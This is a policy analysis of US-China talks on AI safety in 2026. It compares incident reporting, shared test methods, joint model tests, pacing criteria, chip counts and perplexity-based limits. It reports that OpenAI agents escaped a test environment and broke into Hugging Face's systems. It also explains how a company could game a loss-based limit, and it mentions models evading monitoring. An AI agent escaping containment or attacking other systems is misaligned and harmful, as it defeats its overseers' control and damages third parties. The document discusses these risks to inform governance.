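Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI but gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

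American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September, just before Xi visited Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Chinese text called the dialogue the "AI Dialogue". The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, not just what researchers call superintelligence.

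The incident channel differs from a shared assessment, which would estimate how capable or dangerous AI agents are before one escapes. Through the channel, Beijing might learn that an American AI agent had escaped and attacked a Chinese company, which could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But a government could report every incident honestly and still race as hard as before. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

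On 10 November, Bessent described the official plan closest to a joint assessment, an exchange of testing methods but not results. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", in remarks that ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reproduces from Reuters.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither government could easily check what software the other's commanders use. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes'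 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Other events that week pointed towards competition. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne. In September, Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, had asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

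### Sharing methods but not results

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that officials and technical experts from both countries meet regularly to compare how they handle a short list of dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage power grids or other critical systems. The two sides would not bargain, and neither would owe anything in return for what the other shared.

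Knight and Singer explain how the two countries could assess AI jointly without giving away secrets, by discussing how to run tests but not the results. In one kind of test, researchers with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory and try to make a harmless substance in place of a dangerous one. The study measures whether an AI model makes them faster or more accurate than published literature alone would. American and Chinese scientists could agree on laboratory security and suitable harmless substances without revealing which questions get the most help from a model.

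Sharing test methods without results would protect secrets and help prepare for a shared assessment, but it might not bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer. Both could adopt the same test, run it in private, and never learn that their results differed.

A joint assessment could change what each government believes about the other. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it takes none. Talks often make it clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan's aim is confidence in how well the other side understands the technology and its risks, not trust in its intentions. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, a government that sees its rival take the danger seriously has some reason to think the rival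 is more likely to hold back. The evidence is fairly weak, though. In 1958 the seriousness of the Soviet scientists in Geneva reassured a Western delegate, but Moscow resumed nuclear testing three years later.

Sharing test methods can also reveal secrets. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for an ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. He suggests sharing only techniques that add far more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Researchers would have to estimate those percentages before sharing a technique, and their estimates may not be reliable.

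Agreeing on definitions should be easier. Before the first talks, analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to agree on basic terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. But some definitions have consequences. Shortly before the September talks, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, said the talks should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Washington could accept that distinction and still count Chinese hacking models as a security threat, while Beijing counted American chip controls as competition.

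Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

Knight and Singer cite gene editing as evidence that shared standards can work. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules closer to those in Europe and North America. However, China was not competing with the United States to edit embryos, so it gave up little by tightening its rules.

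### Sharing reports of misuse and accidents

In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Chan describes a limited exchange of misuse data. The two countries might share the questions people had put to a model, the model's answers, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and the types of group involved. Each could check some of this against its own companies' records, since the same group might use models from both countries. However, a question that got past an American company's safeguards would also show Beijing how to get past them.

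The US government has reportedly suggested a looser arrangement in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, considers this inadequate after the accidents of summer 2026.

In the most serious of these accidents, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The think tank wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the incident and answer their questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, calling the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like.

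This kind of evidence is probably more persuasive than a framework. It is also easier to check, because the victim was a separate company that could confirm or contradict OpenAI's account. China already knows part of what happened, since an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped contain the agents, according to Xiao. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack. Evidence of danger did slow one developer, but it had largely resumed training by September.

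An honest briefing could also make the technology look more attractive, because an agent that can break into a company without human help is useful to a military that can control it, even though it is dangerous to everyone if it escapes. When Western scientists described the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union likewise had reason to listen both for the danger and for the military value.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper by Godek and Elmgren from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes making such reviews routine through a permanent body with separate groups for military and civilian matters. It would agree on definitions, exchange information on risks and domestic rules, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The September agreement covers incident reporting. The reviews would come closest to a shared assessment, because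 experts from both countries would study the same event and might agree on its cause.

Godek and Elmgren base the design on the regular talks that American and Chinese officers hold under a maritime agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude from such cases that talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

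### Testing together or side by side

Xiao has suggested "joint or parallel scenario exercises", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. In a parallel exercise, each government might work through the same imagined crisis on its own, then compare decisions with the other. Suppose the scenario is a blackout in Shanghai that an American AI system caused by accident. American officials would learn how quickly Chinese officials suspected an attack, and could decide what to tell them in a real crisis. Neither side could be sure that the other had played honestly, since officials might act more calmly in an exercise than in a real blackout, or hide their plans.

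Joint tests of AI models would produce firmer evidence. The state television post that asked for a definition of security threats also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Many observers read the post as a statement of China's conditions for the talks. The post did not explain what joint testing meant, and the Center for American Progress wants a working group to find out.

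The two countries would begin joint assessments with unequal access to each other's models. Americans can already download most leading Chinese models and test them in private, while the strongest American models run only on their developers' computers. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos after the company announced the model in April 2026. They quote Triolo as calling Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". American and British institutes test models together, but their governments are allies.

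Testing the newest models would also show how close the race is. Based on the race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, both sides might take more risks if the gap turned out to be two months rather than eight, at least when a small lead can decide the race.

The two governments could avoid much of this by testing models that anyone can download. Both can already run Kimi K3, so neither would learn anything new from a joint test about who is ahead. The test could still give them a common estimate of how much the model helps an amateur hacker and how easily a user can remove its safeguards. Either government could repeat the test if it doubted the result. The main weakness is that testing a public model would provide little evidence about loss of control, which is most likely to begin with a more capable system that a company has not released.

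Experts outside government could probably start on joint assessments sooner than governments could. A scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy wants unofficial talks on risk assessment to continue, so that experts can reach a consensus that governments might later use. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen such dialogues since 2023, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Xiao says that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to know taking part won't make it harder for them to travel later.

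### Agreeing when to slow down

The Center for American Progress's proposal goes further than the others by asking the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development. Before the September talks, it recommended an emergency line, a definition of the threats that would require slowing down, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control. The governments created the emergency line and set a date for more talks, but the terms they announced do not mention pacing.

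A shared definition would matter mainly for what each side expects of the other. On 8 September Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is his real objection, the United States is in a stag hunt, and evidence that China would slow down could change US policy. Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Either man may have chosen his argument because it was convenient.

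Beijing might have its own reasons to agree. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears a Chinese company doing so, because it believes it can control Chinese companies. A nationwide disaster could threaten the party's rule, so even a government that cares mainly about its own power could want a slowdown. This is an outside guess about Chinese thinking.

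Any agreed criteria would need monitoring quick enough that neither side could gain much by cheating. The criteria could also intensify the race. If both countries promised to slow down once AI could do most of an AI researcher's work, each would have to disclose how close it was, and one might speed up after learning that the other was closer.

Publishing research on how to control AI would reveal less. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States could benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers might then release safer models. That seems likely, but better control could also make a government willing to deploy a system it would otherwise hold back, as in Stafford's model.

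### Counting chips

Gan discusses a plan in which each country declares its computing power and inspectors count the chips. The plan would change estimates of how fast the rival can advance. Inspectors could compare a declaration with sales records and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. A full declaration might calm Washington by confirming how few advanced chips China has.

China has an obvious reason to refuse a chip count. Many of its companies' best chips are in foreign data centres, and Washington could use a list of them to target its next restrictions. A chip count would also miss improvements in software. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Since Chinese models trail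 by only months, a chip count on its own would probably make China look further behind than it is.

The table compares the proposals.

| What the two sides would share | Belief it could change | How the other side could check | How it could feed racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and test methods | Whether the rival takes the danger seriously | Read its rules and question its experts | Some tests help to build the ability they measure |
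| Reports of misuse | How dangerous criminals with AI are | Compare with its own companies' records | Reveals weak safeguards |
| Reviews of accidents | How likely developers are to lose control | Ask the victims | Advertises what AI can do |
| Scenario exercises | How the rival would react in a crisis | Hardly at all before a real crisis | Reveals crisis plans |
| Joint tests of public models | How dangerous those models are | Repeat the test | Very little |
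| Joint tests of unreleased models | How dangerous the models are and who is ahead | Get access to both sides' models | Could reveal a close contest |
| Criteria for slowing down | Whether the rival would slow down too | Monitor the laboratories | Shows how near each side is to the limit |
| Computing power | How fast the rival can advance | Inspectors, satellites and sales records | Could guide new chip controls |

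### A yardstick for capability

A joint assessment of capability would need a measure that both sides accept. The American companies have not agreed on one among themselves. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz quotes him as acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

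As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every word fragment that could come next. Its loss is the average of

−log(probability it gave to the fragment that did come next),

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. Its loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

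Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Companies measure loss after a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems, so the measured loss does not reflect any improvement from this second stage. The table lists four OpenAI models that Kaplan compares and their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

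| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and is less capable.

Companies could also manipulate the measured loss. A company that wants to stay above a minimum loss could make its model reserve a fifth of the probability at every step of the test for a symbol that never appears in real text. This raises the loss by log(1/0.8), or 0.22, which is almost the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems. The company could then remove the trick and use the model at full strength. A rival would notice the trick if it could run the model, but not if it received only the score.

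Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This objection does not depend on Anthropic's motives, though Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors and each may prefer a limit that hampers the other more.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit on perplexity might slow AI progress. It covers 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scored on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore leave about half of the progress untouched, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies neatly to the leading closed models, especially if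 a limit made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training, which would leave even more progress untouched.

For the United States and China, perplexity has an advantage over the exams CAISI uses because testers can choose text written after both countries finished training their models, so neither side's models could have been trained on it. Ivanov did this, and his estimate barely changed between computer code, web pages and other text. But he could only test models whose raw versions are public. The United States could measure most Chinese models itself, but China would have to trust the American scores.

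Two countries might also make a race less likely by exchanging trends in their companies' perplexity scores. Kaplan notes that nobody can compare one company's score with another's, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Outsiders can compare only how fast the scores are improving. That is enough for a government to tell whether its rival has slowed down, and it doesn't reveal who is ahead or how close the contest is. The countries would still need a way to catch a company that manipulated its scores or switched to reinforcement learning.

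Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evasion of monitoring would probably be the best subject for a joint assessment, because a model that hides its behaviour is dangerous to its owner too. A general capability score mainly shows each government what it would gain by winning the AI race.

### Evaluators inside the companies

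Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They could run unreleased models, notice manipulated scores, and see within days that a company had resumed full speed. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay on limits names an outside verifier. In the second essay, however, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September significantly hurt its competitive position.

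If each country's evaluators worked in its own companies, each government would still have to trust the other's evaluators. The Chinese state television post demanded that the United States first submit its own companies to independent audits. American law is moving that way. According to the Center for American Progress, an Illinois law will require such audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. But Beijing might not accept an audit that satisfied an Illinois court.

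Foreign evaluators would be more convincing but would raise the old conflict between transparency and security, because anyone who can check a model thoroughly can also learn how its developer made it. Evaluators could instead come from a third country and report only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit, much like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risks with both powers. However, the institute tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, so Beijing might not consider it neutral.

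Chinese companies may also have fewer safety results to share. Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published any safety results with a new model over the past year, according to the column in Jewish World Review. Knight and Singer argue that cooperation is only as valuable as the technical ability each side brings to it, so China would first have to invest in testing. An exchange could speed up that investment by giving Chinese institutes a reason to produce results worth exchanging.

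### Objections to talking

The Center for American Progress says its critics mainly object that China would not negotiate in good faith, that nobody could monitor an agreement, and that any agreement would weaken the United States against its most serious rival. The monitoring objection is the strongest, but it applies mostly to agreements to slow AI development. Either side can repeat a joint test of a public model, so such a test does not require good faith.

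A deeper objection is that the two governments may fear different things. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* observes that some American policymakers see China itself as the top AI safety risk. Bessent, who led the American side in preparing the September agreement, said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official with this view could agree with every finding of a joint study and still conclude that the United States should go faster.

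Defenders of the talks want different things from them. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials who read it have a good reason to send people who know little. Diplomats without technical knowledge can't reveal technical secrets, so the mismatch in Geneva may have been partly deliberate.

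The defenders also disagree about whether talks should lead to limits. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. Beijing would probably see that as the one-sided arrangement Cai warned against. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines until regular exchanges have built a minimum of trust, and Sheehan would treat binding agreements as a bonus.

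Sheehan's approach is more likely to survive the next dispute over chips because it asks each country to do only what it already considers in its own interest. For the same reason, it might not slow either country down. A government that races because it expects its rival to race needs some assurance that the rival will stop, and exchanging testing methods does not provide that. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly, and says the two countries would then have to adapt fast.
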